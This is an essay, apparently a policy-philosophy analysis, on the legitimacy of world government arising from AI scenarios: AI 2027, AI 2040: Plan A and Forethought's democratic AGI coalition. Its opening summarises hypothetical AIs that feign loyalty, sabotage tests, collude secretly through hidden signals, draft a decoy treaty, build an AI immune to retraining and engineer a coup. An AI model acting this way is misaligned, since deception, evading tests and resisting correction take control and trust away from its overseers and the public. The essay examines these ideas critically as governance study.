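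By summer, China has a superintelligence of its own, DeepCent-2, which is only pretending to be loyal. American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts about this, but the Chinese government suspects a trick. It runs some tests that the Americans suggest, and DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has sabotaged them. The two AIs then make a deal:

1. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, perhaps through hints in published text that only another superintelligence would notice. It admits that it cares nothing for China and asks what Safer-4 will offer.
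2. They divide the resources of space according to their relative power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 leaves the Earth to Safer-4. For a few per cent more of space, it would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet.
3. They write a decoy treaty to show to the public, which gives both governments almost everything they want.
4. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce their terms. This duty takes precedence over any later order or attempt at retraining.
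5. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. Once most chips are of this kind, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

The same chips and the same AI enforce both the public treaty and the secret one, so a government that installs them to keep the peace also installs the rest. The parties know very different things about what they are accepting:

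| Party | What it knows | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | The whole bargain | The whole bargain |
| The White House | The whole bargain, because Safer-4 reports it accurately | The public treaty, and the secret one by going ahead |
| The Chinese government | The public treaty | The public treaty |
| The American and Chinese publics | The public treaty, once it is news | Nothing formally, though they are delighted |
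| Other countries | Presumably the public treaty | Nothing |

Both governments want the peace they agreed to, and the public treaty probably prevents a nuclear war. But the Chinese government did not consent to the secret part of the bargain. In the first article of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says that a treaty does not make peace if it secretly reserves grounds for a future war, and this bargain comes close to that by leaving one party free to overthrow the other. Kant also thought that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while it stays secret, and the Chinese government would certainly have refused the chips if it had known what they were for. In the White House's defence, it had already warned the Chinese about DeepCent-2, and they had not believed the warning.

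Consensus-1 is a stricter version of the treaty-following AI that Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed. With their agents, it matters who can amend the treaty or replace the agents. Two AIs wrote the treaty that Consensus-1 follows, and apparently nobody can amend it or replace Consensus-1. A Congress elected in 2040 could not reopen the division of space, however many Americans wanted it to. AI 2027 later mentions property rights in space as one of the questions that call for a collective decision, but by then the two AIs have already settled the largest part of it. If world government means final, enforceable authority over the whole world, the treaty creates one for the subjects it covers, about two years before any country joins the American-led one.

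### From protests to a coup

Around 2030, surprisingly widespread pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the effort. The protests grow into a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, and democratic elections follow. The American and Chinese superintelligences have been planning this for years. Similar events happen in other countries.

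It is hard to say how far the Chinese people consented to this. Many of the protesters presumably want democracy and take risks for it. But if a superintelligence has spent years arranging the conditions for a protest, the size of the crowd doesn't show how many people would have come without its help. AI 2027 also doesn't say who in Washington, if anyone, gave the order, though the White House has known since July 2028 that overthrowing the Chinese government was an option.

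Elections can sometimes make up for a bad beginning. In April 1974, junior officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship almost without bloodshed. A year later, about nine in ten registered voters helped elect an assembly to write a constitution. The officers kept an unelected Council of the Revolution with powers over the army and the constitution until parliament abolished it in 1982. Hardly anyone now thinks Portugal's government is illegitimate because it began with a coup.

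Unlike the Portuguese, who knew who had carried out their coup, Chinese voters in 2030 might not understand what kind of change they were approving. They may realise that the Party's AI betrayed it, but they would also need to know about the bargain of 2028. In the American case, AI 2027 would count it as subverting democracy if the Committee hid its power behind elaborate lies and permanently denied people access to honest AI. The same strict standard should apply in China.

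The vote might also be less free than it looks. In a passage on how people could use AI to seize power, AI 2027 describes a "superficial democracy" in which AIs either fake the elections or manipulate opinion so well that they don't need to. An AI that can orchestrate a national uprising could probably manipulate opinion that well, and an accurate ballot count might not reveal it.

The American election of 2028 is a milder example. The Committee gives both parties equal access to its AI for their campaigns, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of whistleblowers. In May, however, the government releases a small version of Safer-4 to the public without disclosing that it has been instructed to improve people's opinion of AI. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of experts without giving details. His opponent says Congress should be in charge, and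 he replies that Congress would be too slow. He is far behind in March but wins easily in November. The count is honest and the candidates compete on nearly equal terms, but the voters don't know about the bargain their government has accepted.

The officers in Lisbon eventually lost their power to an elected parliament, which is the weakest point in the comparison with China. Suppose a teacher in Chengdu votes in 2031 for a party that promises to keep China out of the world government and renegotiate the division of space. If the party wins, it can reform the schools and cut taxes. But its computers follow the treaty over any order from Beijing, so it can't escape the bargain of 2028, which it may not know about. The teacher also can't vote out anyone on the Oversight Committee, which sits in another country.

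Free elections could still give the new Chinese government a better claim to rule than the Communist Party, which never risked losing power in a national election, and this improvement would have come without any deaths. But elections would legitimise only the government in Beijing, not the American authority above it. Kleingeld's objection to wars of liberation applies here too, because people can want to be rid of their rulers without wanting to join their liberators' federation.

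### The United Nations name

AI 2027 describes the founding of the world government in a single sentence, in which countries join a "highly-federalized" body "under United Nations branding but obvious U.S. control". The word "join" suggests that governments agree to it, and a loose federation might leave them much self-rule. AI 2027 mentions no assembly, court or right to leave, and it doesn't say what happens to a country that stays out.

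Some of the governments that consent may owe their existence to the coups, in which case the Americans and their AI have helped choose the people who agree to American control. Amending the United Nations Charter would be a lawful way to turn the organization into a government, but an amendment must be ratified by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. China is one of the five, so one of the required ratifications would come from a government that took power through the coup.

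The familiar name might help people accept the new government. Weber would have counted their acceptance as legitimacy, but it would not give the government a right to rule. The American control is at least obvious, which makes it less deceptive than the decoy treaty. But calling the government "American" may also mislead people, because Americans themselves may not control the Committee.

### Who controls the Committee

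AI 2027 acknowledges this last problem. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls the final stage "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and adds that the members, "thankfully", do mostly good with their power. A note compares the members to the Conditioners in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, people who can shape all later generations as they please. The ending closes with a passage headed "So who rules the future?", and none of the earlier hopeful worlds has an equivalent passage.

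In AI 2027's hopeful ending, the Committee has the hard power but mostly leaves democratic politics alone. AI 2027 says this can't last, because people will eventually use cheap AI to work out how powerful the Committee is and demand that it hand over control. The Committee will then have to give up its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy, and AI 2027 considers both outcomes plausible.

The Committee might give up control if some members prefer democracy and tell the press or Congress what the others are planning. Congress could do little against a united Committee, because the AIs run much of the government, industry and the military. But if the members are divided, the AIs won't serve just one side, and some members may not want to defend the less democratic position in public. Control could then pass to Congress and perhaps from there to the public.

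Other members might prefer to seize power. Some have no moral objection, and some have done things on their way up that a superintelligent investigator would uncover if they lost control. They could purge their opponents or buy them off with smaller concessions. The AI could also find them a nonviolent method that looks democratic and is very unlikely to fail. AI 2027 suggests that the decisive struggle would take place in 2028, because Safer-4 could predict all this. By 2030 the members would probably know who had won, though others might not.

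This account is frank and more pessimistic than the rockets and new colonies just before it would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, goes further, describing the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". The scenario's closing passage is more hopeful than that, since the Committee may still give up its power.

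Even the better outcome would mainly help Americans, because the bodies that might restrain the Committee are the American press, Congress and voters. AI 2027 argues that a larger group such as Congress is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. That is probably true, but a Kenyan or a Chinese citizen would then depend on the kindness of legislators she can't vote for. Pettit would call this domination even if the legislators were always kind. Congress would also still have to decide who counts as "everyone", a question the Committee left unanswered.

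In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo suggests how a democracy might control such an AI. He says the likely result of the race is "something like an oligarchy", but points out that the United States has a powerful army without being ruled by it. The comparison is encouraging up to a point. American soldiers swear to uphold the Constitution and can refuse an unlawful order. An AI would do the same only if its Spec put the law above the Committee, and the Committee would have to approve that.

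When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo about world government, he went beyond American institutions and said he wanted a process that gives everyone a vote on the values of the most powerful AIs, and a right to honest answers about history and about who holds power. Such a vote would settle who "everyone" is by including them, which the Committee never did. It would be very hard to organise, because no worldwide electoral roll exists and the Chinese government would be unlikely to let its citizens vote on an American company's AI. In this scenario, it would also have to take place before July 2028, because Consensus-1 will not obey a later vote that conflicts with the treaty.

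## AI 2040: Plan A and its US–China consortium

The AI 2027 team recommended neither of that scenario's two endings. The team's recommendation came in July 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of". According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Thomas Larsen led the project and wrote the scenario with five co-authors, including Kokotajlo. They recommend the plan and predict its consequences year by year. They put the chance that governments will carry it out at 3 to 15 per cent.

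Much of the scenario deals with chips, inspections and AI safety, but it also outlines a constitution, because someone has to make the rules for AI. By 2035 AIs and robots do about 85 per cent of all work, measured by economic value, so whoever makes those rules regulates most of the economy.

### A deal between two governments

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue in the American election of 2028. The next year the president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes an agreement to China. China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it built superintelligence first. Both sides declare their large data centres, admit each other's inspectors and stop training new models until each can verify what the other is doing. By the end of 2029 most of the world has joined the arrangement, which is called the Consortium.

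In 2030 the Consortium adopts four principles. Its members will slow down whenever safety requires it, make almost all AI research public, let companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, and keep progress reversible. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check on it, and there is no central regulator, as 80,000 Hours explains in its introduction to the Kokotajlo interview.

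China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where each can easily destroy the other's. This threat deters both governments from breaking the deal, since one that did would lose most of the computers it had gained. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the mutual restraints that Deudney proposed for nuclear weapons, and it gives nobody the position that the Oversight Committee holds in AI 2027.

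The US and Chinese governments set up the Consortium. American voters have some influence, since they choose a president in an election about AI. Chinese citizens have no such vote, and other countries join after the main terms are set. In August 2026 the authors suggested that it might be better to start with American regulation and extend it abroad later. This might be quicker, but other countries would then be joining rules that the US government had written for itself.

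Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact, rather than a founding treaty that the parties sign before going home. The alliance shows that bitter rivals can cooperate closely, but it is less reassuring for third countries. At Yalta in 1945, the leaders of the great powers settled Poland's eastern border without the Polish government in exile, whose soldiers were fighting on their side. The alliance also fell apart within a few years of defeating the common enemy, whereas the Consortium has to last for more than a decade.

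### What the other countries receive

Scott Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and wrote some of the text of Plan A. He explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. He calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He says including them isn't strictly necessary, since they can't do much with AI on their own, but is a nice gesture.

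Kokotajlo gives other countries a larger role. He told 80,000 Hours that the US and China would consult them from the start, because many of them have AI programmes or make parts of the chips. He said "We sort of handwave" about how much power each country would end up with.

In the scenario, the United States gets 35 per cent of the world's computing power and robots, China 20 per cent and all other countries 45 per cent. At today's populations, the American share per person is about seven times China's and about fifteen times that of the rest of the world. The American government pays every adult a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, which grows to about $1 million by 2035. Over the same period, the average dividend outside the United States rises from $1,200 to $9,000. The authors call this a concession to political reality and say they don't consider it fair.

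The 45 per cent goes mainly to countries with nuclear weapons, data centres or chip factories. The examples in the text include Pakistan but not Indonesia, which has more people and no nuclear weapons. The list is only illustrative, but it clearly rewards countries that could obstruct the deal. This is a sensible way to secure peace, but it would also give a government that expected such a deal in 2029 a reason to start a nuclear programme in 2027.

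Even $9,000 a year would transform the life of a poor family, so most governments might join gladly. But a country that refused would presumably get no new chips, because the United States and China jointly control the supply and let manufacturers sell only to licensed customers. It would also have to live beside economies that were growing by half every year. Core Central's neighbours faced the same pressure, but here two governments apply part of it deliberately.

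### The dispute of 2031

The scenario gives one detailed example of how the Consortium makes a decision. The example also appears in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job from little data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits worldwide soon notice. Continual learning would be very lucrative, but regulators approve a model by studying it before release, and their approval would give little assurance of safety if the model could learn something dangerous afterwards. Any secret AI project could also copy the method.

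Chinese regulators think continual learning is acceptable, while American regulators and outside assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten each other and yell. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too, and the regulators work out the details.

The Consortium bans a training practice everywhere when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" generally agree that it is unsafe. AI 2040: Plan A presents this general pattern as an equilibrium, meaning the result that bargaining tends to produce, and nobody in the story counts votes or assigns weights.

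If each country's influence were proportional to its share of computing power, the United States could form a majority against China with a little over a third of the other countries' weight. But China could still refuse to comply and, if the dispute got bad enough, destroy the data centres in Mongolia, so the president needs Xi's agreement even with a majority. The other countries together would have 45 per cent of the weight, so they could not ban anything that both the United States and China wanted to keep.

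Outsiders could still influence policy. If researchers in Jakarta first discovered the danger of continual learning, they could publish their findings and persuade American regulators. Few international bodies give outsiders so much information. But an Indonesian hospital that wanted a continually learning AI for diagnosis would have to obey the ban and would have no court in which to challenge it. Under the Chicago draft, even a small island country could have challenged a world law before judges from every region.

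### Does the deal need a procedure?

The LessWrong critique argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains in detail how the two powers would watch and threaten each other, but hardly explains how they would settle a disagreement. Countries usually sign agreements so that less depends on raw power. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, can take a dispute to a panel that may rule against the stronger party. In Plan A, if a phone call doesn't settle the dispute, each side wrecks a growing part of the other's economy, and the critic asks whether the goal is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

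The critic also doubts that decisions weighted by clout would be wise. In the scenario, the Consortium repeatedly chooses well, for instance when it pauses AI progress in 2035, but nothing in its structure explains why. The critic suspects that "AI 2040: Plan A" leaves out a decision procedure because none would suit both countries. If the United States and China are the only voters, they can deadlock, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

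Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and that he thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better than power politics and said the team would adopt it if it worked. He argued that even without a procedure, open research and mutual deterrence would significantly improve on the present, in which companies race in secret.

The critic answered that the lack of structure might stop governments from signing. Each would be giving its main rival the means to cripple its economy, and the rival might use them for reasons unrelated to AI, such as economic advantage or a president's bad judgement. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air. Governments would have no such signal for dangerous AI, only a panel of experts who often disagree.

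Kokotajlo's comparison with the present is fair and justifies preferring Plan A to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't give the Consortium a right to rule countries that have no part in its bargaining. He is also probably right that nobody can write detailed rules in 2026 for technology that may exist in 2035. But a procedure can be useful without detailed rules or a deciding vote. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission where each could question the other's compliance with their missile treaty. The commission dealt with many smaller questions without a neutral judge, though it failed to settle a long quarrel over a Soviet radar station in Siberia, which Moscow admitted in 1989 had broken the treaty.

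The two powers could also agree in advance on whether a disputed practice is legal while they disagree. If it were legal until both sides banned it, the Chinese company could have continued its work in 2031 unless Xi gave in. If it were illegal until both sides allowed it, the American regulators would have gotten their way without a phone call. Alexander describes the general limit on AI capabilities in the second way, since both countries raise it together. Extending this rule to every new method would be safer, but it would let officials in either country block the other's inventions because they competed with domestic products.

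### Governments and their own citizens

The Consortium protects each great power from the other better than it protects people from their own governments. In Plan A, governments gain physical access to the data centres where most AI runs. The critic points out that by then people will use AI to run a business or plan an election campaign, so a government that could read their conversations would know almost everything. Plan A includes privacy rules, but it caps fully private use by consumers at the computing power of 100,000 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip), which is a millionth of the cap for use without such privacy. The United States can retaliate if China hides a data centre, but outsiders have little reason to stop either government from reading its citizens' private conversations.

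Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse if the United States kept racing China, with fewer companies and more secrecy. Of the alternatives the team considered, he thought only a complete halt to AI development might plausibly raise fewer worries about surveillance. He added that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to run. These are real concessions, and a government could start with them to make the plan more acceptable, but they would still depend on its willingness to keep its own rules.

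Another commenter argued more generally that for every plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a similar plan that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and that those people will prefer it. A defender of Plan A answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are much less dangerous than one global dictator. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't claim power would be less concentrated than it is today, only less than under the other plans the team considered. He also said that openness wouldn't be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

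His main safeguards are competition and public research. With many companies in many countries at a similar level, no single army of AIs could overpower the rest. Anyone could inspect how a company had trained its model, so a president would find it hard to make the AIs secretly loyal to himself. This would be a large improvement on AI 2027, where voters don't know who gives the AIs their orders. But somebody has to act on what the public discovers. In a democracy, a court or the voters could do that, but Chinese citizens might learn whom their AIs obeyed and be unable to change it.

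The safeguards also depend on independent companies surviving. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why an American government that feared AI and faced angry voters wouldn't take the companies over. It has the legal means, and in the AI 2027 scenario the president uses one of them to shut down five companies' projects. The commenter also doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership. If the commenter is right, the Consortium's many competing developers would shrink to a few national ones, each answering to a head of government.

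### Handing over the sovereignty layer

In 2035, when AIs match the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops making them more capable and spends the following years learning how to make them trustworthy. In Alexander's account, once people are very sure they have succeeded, perhaps around 2040, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. The American president and the Chinese leader still make the day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles. If somebody attempts a coup and orders a launch for no reason, the AI refuses.

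He argues that the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war or the collapse of the deal, come from people behaving badly, so a trustworthy AI should have the final say over them. Hamamoto's summary of the scenario itself describes a handover at least as large, in which institutions and equipment pass to AIs until humans could no longer shut them all down.

The two layers would be hard to separate. After Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 presidential election, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner. The Constitutional Council threw out votes from the north and declared Laurent Gbagbo the winner. Both men took the oath of office, and about 3,000 people died before Ouattara's side won. An AI in charge of the army would have had to decide which man was attempting a coup. A correct decision might have prevented the war, but the AI would have chosen the president and, through him, the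 country's policies.

The sovereignty layer also seems to cover leaving the Consortium, because Alexander lists the breakdown of the deal among the things the AIs should prevent. Until 2040 a country can leave if it accepts the loss of its new data centres, but afterwards it apparently can't. The Consortium begins as an agreement that its two main members enforce against each other, and with the handover it becomes a full world government, at least over war and AI.

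Neither Alexander's account nor Hamamoto's makes clear who would authorise this. Regulators loosen the requirements step by step, and Alexander writes that "we" hand over the power. The decision would reverse the agreement Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. It would probably also require amending the American Constitution, which makes the president commander-in-chief. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states, so passing one would be a demanding form of actual consent. The pause from 2035 to 2040 leaves enough time for an amendment and for votes in other countries.

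Every state with nuclear weapons, currently nine, would also have to take part. If North Korea kept its missiles under human command, the AIs could not guarantee the peace. The other states could offer it more money, build defences or disarm it by force. Alexander doesn't discuss which they would choose, but disarming it by force would mean that the new order began with an attack on a country that had refused to join.

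Kokotajlo stresses that the plan sets no deadline for the handover. If researchers haven't solved the safety problems by 2040, governments can extend the pause for as long as they like. This is one of the plan's best features, and AI 2027's hopeful ending has nothing like it. But a mistake would matter most once the handover is made, and the Consortium's principle of reversibility lapses at that point.

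A partial remedy would be to let people take the power back under strict conditions, for example if every nuclear state and two-thirds of all other countries agreed. No single government could then use the rule to escape the deal. The AIs would have to respect such a decision, and exercises would be the only way to test beforehand whether they would. Even so, the rule would give later generations a lawful way to take back power.

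Alexander expects disagreements to continue after the handover. Countries with AIs might give them the country's values or let companies and individuals choose. The AIs would then settle conflicts through economic bargaining that humans couldn't understand. People could follow the 2031 argument over continual learning, but by the 2040s they would have to accept the results of similar bargaining without being able to judge them, which is Rost's objection to superintelligent rule. A country without its own AIs would have no representative in the bargaining.

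All of this assumes the AIs are trustworthy. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". In comparing the plans, the authors estimate a 19 to 30 per cent chance that misaligned AIs take over under Plan A. They recommend the plan because they think most alternatives are worse. They have some sympathy for an indefinite halt, but they expect it to break down. A person could reasonably accept these odds to avoid a greater danger, but under Plan A two governments would largely accept them on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom could not vote for either government.

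### Who gets the galaxies

The longest-lasting decision in the scenario concerns the resources of space. Alexander says the team moved it into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that details about auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The epilogue gives everyone on Earth a share that they can sell. Its rules forbid slavery and torture, and the supplement suggests enforcing property rights through a requirement on every colonising probe, as Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* notes.

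This is far more equal than the bargain in AI 2027, where two AIs divide space in secret. A subsistence farmer and a billionaire receive the same share, and communities with incompatible ideas of a good life can each build their own society instead of fighting over one. But some readers object that letting people sell their shares freely would make the wealth inequality of the 2030s permanent. The rich could buy other people's galaxies, and the sellers' descendants would form an underclass for as long as the property rights lasted.

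Defenders can reply that this underclass would be rich by 2026 standards and that nobody would have to sell. They can also say that a ban on sales would stop people from exchanging something they don't want for something they do. For a person with no interest in distant stars, a house near her family may be a good trade.

Russia tried something similar on a smaller scale. From 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money, or couldn't tell what a voucher was worth, and sold theirs cheaply. Much of Russian industry soon belonged to a few owners. Space would be harder to value than a steelworks, though honest AI advisers might help people avoid the worst deals.

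Even with better advice, people would start from very unequal incomes. By 2035 an American adult receives about $1 million a year, while the average dividend elsewhere is $9,000. If people could sell their shares soon afterwards, Americans would be able to outbid almost everyone, and a temporary concession to American voters would decide who owned the galaxies. Governments could reduce this effect by delaying sales until incomes were closer together, or by letting people lease their shares but not sell them. A thousand-year lease would still give the farmer something to trade, and her descendants would get the galaxy back.

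## The first AGI project as a world government: the case for a democratic coalition

Plan A works only if Washington and Beijing agree to slow down together, which it considers unlikely. If they never agree, whoever builds AGI first may end up governing everyone. Forethought, a nonprofit research group, considered this possibility in January 2026 and argued that a coalition of democracies that includes the United States should run the project. Forethought holds this view weakly and doesn't claim that such a coalition would be best all things considered. It admits, for example, that governments face fewer checks than companies and might handle AI safety less competently.

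### From a project board to a world government

The argument starts with a project that can make AGI follow instructions. The project has to decide what those instructions are, and it will probably write them down in a constitution, like the Spec in AI 2027. The constitution won't cover every case, so somebody needs the authority to interpret and amend it. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would then control how the AGI and its successors behave, since the AGI would help build those successors.

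The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. This would give the project a decisive strategic advantage unless others restrained it quickly. The project might automate over 99 per cent of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. It could give its power away, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

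The first project to build AGI might not become a world government. That would require an intelligence explosion that was fast, lasted a long time and happened mostly inside one project, and Forethought says only that nobody can rule this out. A company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold chip-making equipment, until it shared the model. An international project that included the whole chip supply chain would be less vulnerable to either threat.

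The arrangement Forethought prefers is therefore also the hardest for outsiders to stop. Today rival states limit one another's power, but in a dominant coalition the members would have to do this themselves, so much depends on the coalition's voting rules.

### Who would control the coalition

Forethought wants governments in charge of the first AGI project because company boards have no experience of governing political power. A company's AGI might answer to its chief executive, who could outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought also expects that a government would intervene anyway, and that a project set up in haste would leave other countries out.

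It illustrates the case for several governments with a simple model. Suppose any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to cooperate to do this, the risk falls from 20 per cent with one leader in charge to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent.

The multiplication assumes that each leader's ambitions are independent of the others'. But democracies in Europe between the wars failed in clusters, and a superintelligence that could talk one leader into a coup might be able to talk four into it. The result also depends on how many leaders would have to cooperate, which can be checked against the draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

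The treaty has nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are essential to making chips. Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Later members can buy 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent is for all countries that keep the rules. Companies can also buy equity, but without votes. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as changing the AI's constitution, deploying a model or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

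The United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so for these the danger returns to 20 per cent on Forethought's own model. For major decisions it needs the support of at least five other founders, which reduces the danger to below 0.01 per cent. It therefore matters a great deal who decides which decisions are major. Deploying a model is clearly a major decision, but assigning half the project's computers to military research might be treated as routine management. The United States can also block any major decision, including an amendment that would reduce its share.

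The treaty's physical safeguards are stronger than its voting rules. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt it. New Zealand's prime minister, for example, could still turn off the computers after losing a vote. But this protection would last only as long as the project needed those computers, and a superintelligence might help its largest shareholder build others.

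### What happened with Intelsat

Forethought took its model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had the technology to build a network alone, but chose a joint project largely to win friends in developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It had left developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per nation.

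The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decisions required another 12.5 per cent, which meant winning some European votes. If the parties still disagreed after 60 days, an additional 8.5 per cent was enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

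The interim agreements committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, took management away from an American company, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Countries with no part in the founding gained real influence within nine years, which is the best evidence for Forethought's view that initial inequality can be temporary.

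The Americans had reasons to accept this that might not apply to AGI. They expected their lead in satellites to shrink. They also needed other countries to allow ground stations and to agree on radio frequencies, which were allocated by an international body where each country had one vote. A project with a superintelligence might increase its lead and need less from its partners every year. Forethought acknowledges that in this case the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

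Its draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Five years could be far too long if the project gains a decisive advantage in the first year, because the other members would then have no way to obtain the concessions they wanted. A deadline before AGI would be safer, with the American majority lapsing automatically if the members have not agreed by then.

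### Fixed votes and growing populations

In Plan A, influence depends on bargaining power, not formal votes. Forethought would set each country's number of votes in writing and keep it fixed. It rejects one vote per country because small countries would have too much power. It estimates that about a hundred countries would have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. Only about sixty members of the United Nations are that small, but the imbalance would still be enormous. It rejects one vote per person because, after AGI, a country could multiply its population at will, either by creating digital citizens or by growing babies in artificial wombs and having robots raise them. The fastest-growing country could then take over the coalition.

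Suppose three countries start a project and divide 100 votes in proportion to their populations. Over the next thirty years, Northland's population stays the same, Eastland's halves, and Westland adds 450 million digital citizens.

| Country | People at the founding | Fixed votes | People after thirty years | Votes if they followed population | Fixed votes per 10 million people after thirty years |
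|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 300 million | 60 | 300 million | 34 | 2 |
| Eastland | 150 million | 30 | 75 million | 9 | 4 |
| Westland | 50 million | 10 | 500 million | 57 | 0.2 |

If votes followed population, Westland could outvote the other two together, perhaps by copying citizens who agree with its government. Fixed votes prevent this, but an Eastlander, who counted the same as a Westlander at the founding, now counts twenty times as much. England had a similar problem before 1832, when the almost deserted Old Sarum elected two members of Parliament and the growing city of Manchester had none of its own.

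Forethought recognises this tension but doesn't resolve it. The members could let voting shares adjust slowly to population, for example by limiting how much a country's share can rise in a decade, but a patient government could still create enough citizens to gain a majority. They could also count only new citizens who can disagree with the government that made them. That would be fairer, but it would require a reliable test of a digital mind's independence.

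Forethought's own treaty would weight votes by equity stake, so citizens would start out with unequal voting power. At today's populations, an American would have about four times as many votes as the average citizen of the other eight founding countries.

### Eight orders of magnitude

Forethought favors stopping at a coalition partly because the United States would not accept a global democracy, and pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. The gain from including everyone might also be small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people with representation increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

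The arithmetic is right, and counting by multiplication makes some sense for measuring moral diversity, as Forethought wants to do. Forethought hopes that people with different values will compromise, and that at least some of them will be thoughtful. The second million people mostly hold the same opinions as the first million, so each addition matters less than the one before.

But diversity depends more on who takes part than on how many do. A hundred people drawn by lot from the whole world might disagree about more than the nine founding governments would. The measure also gives strange results. Replacing a dictator with a thousand oligarchs gains three orders of magnitude, as much as extending the vote from eight million people to eight billion. When Switzerland gave women the federal vote in 1971, its electorate roughly doubled, a gain of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, though hardly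 anyone would call the earlier exclusion of women a small matter.

The argument gives a good reason to prefer the coalition to a single ruler, if those are the only choices. It barely addresses the wrong done to the people still outside the coalition, because it is about how good the group of rulers is for the future, not what those rulers owe anyone.

Forethought adds that neither arrangement would represent most of the beings who matter morally, which are future people, animals and digital minds. That is true, but a coalition could still ask the people of Indonesia what they think, which is impossible with people who haven't been born.

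### What the coalition owes to outsiders

A rival view holds that an authority owes each person it coerces a justification that addresses her as an equal, no matter how many other people it has already satisfied. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a democracy must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as citizens, because it coerces both. David Miller replied that a closed border only removes one option and leaves people free to go elsewhere. Even if Miller is right about borders, his reply would not help a coalition that might be able to disarm every country on Earth.

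The project could justify itself to an outsider in several ways. The simplest is that she will benefit. Under the draft treaty, a country is "in good standing" if it trains no AI system above a set size without permission and does not attack members. In return, it receives a share of the profits, access to some models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade.

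These are valuable benefits, but the members decide who is in good standing, and an outsider has no court to appeal to. India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would have a free share of about 0.9 per cent of the equity. The promise about sovereignty is hard to make credible, since by assumption nobody could punish the project for breaking it. The founders could write the promise into the AI's constitution, as Maas and Olasunkanmi would do with a treaty, but the founders could also amend that constitution later. The promise would be more believable if outside countries could veto such an amendment.

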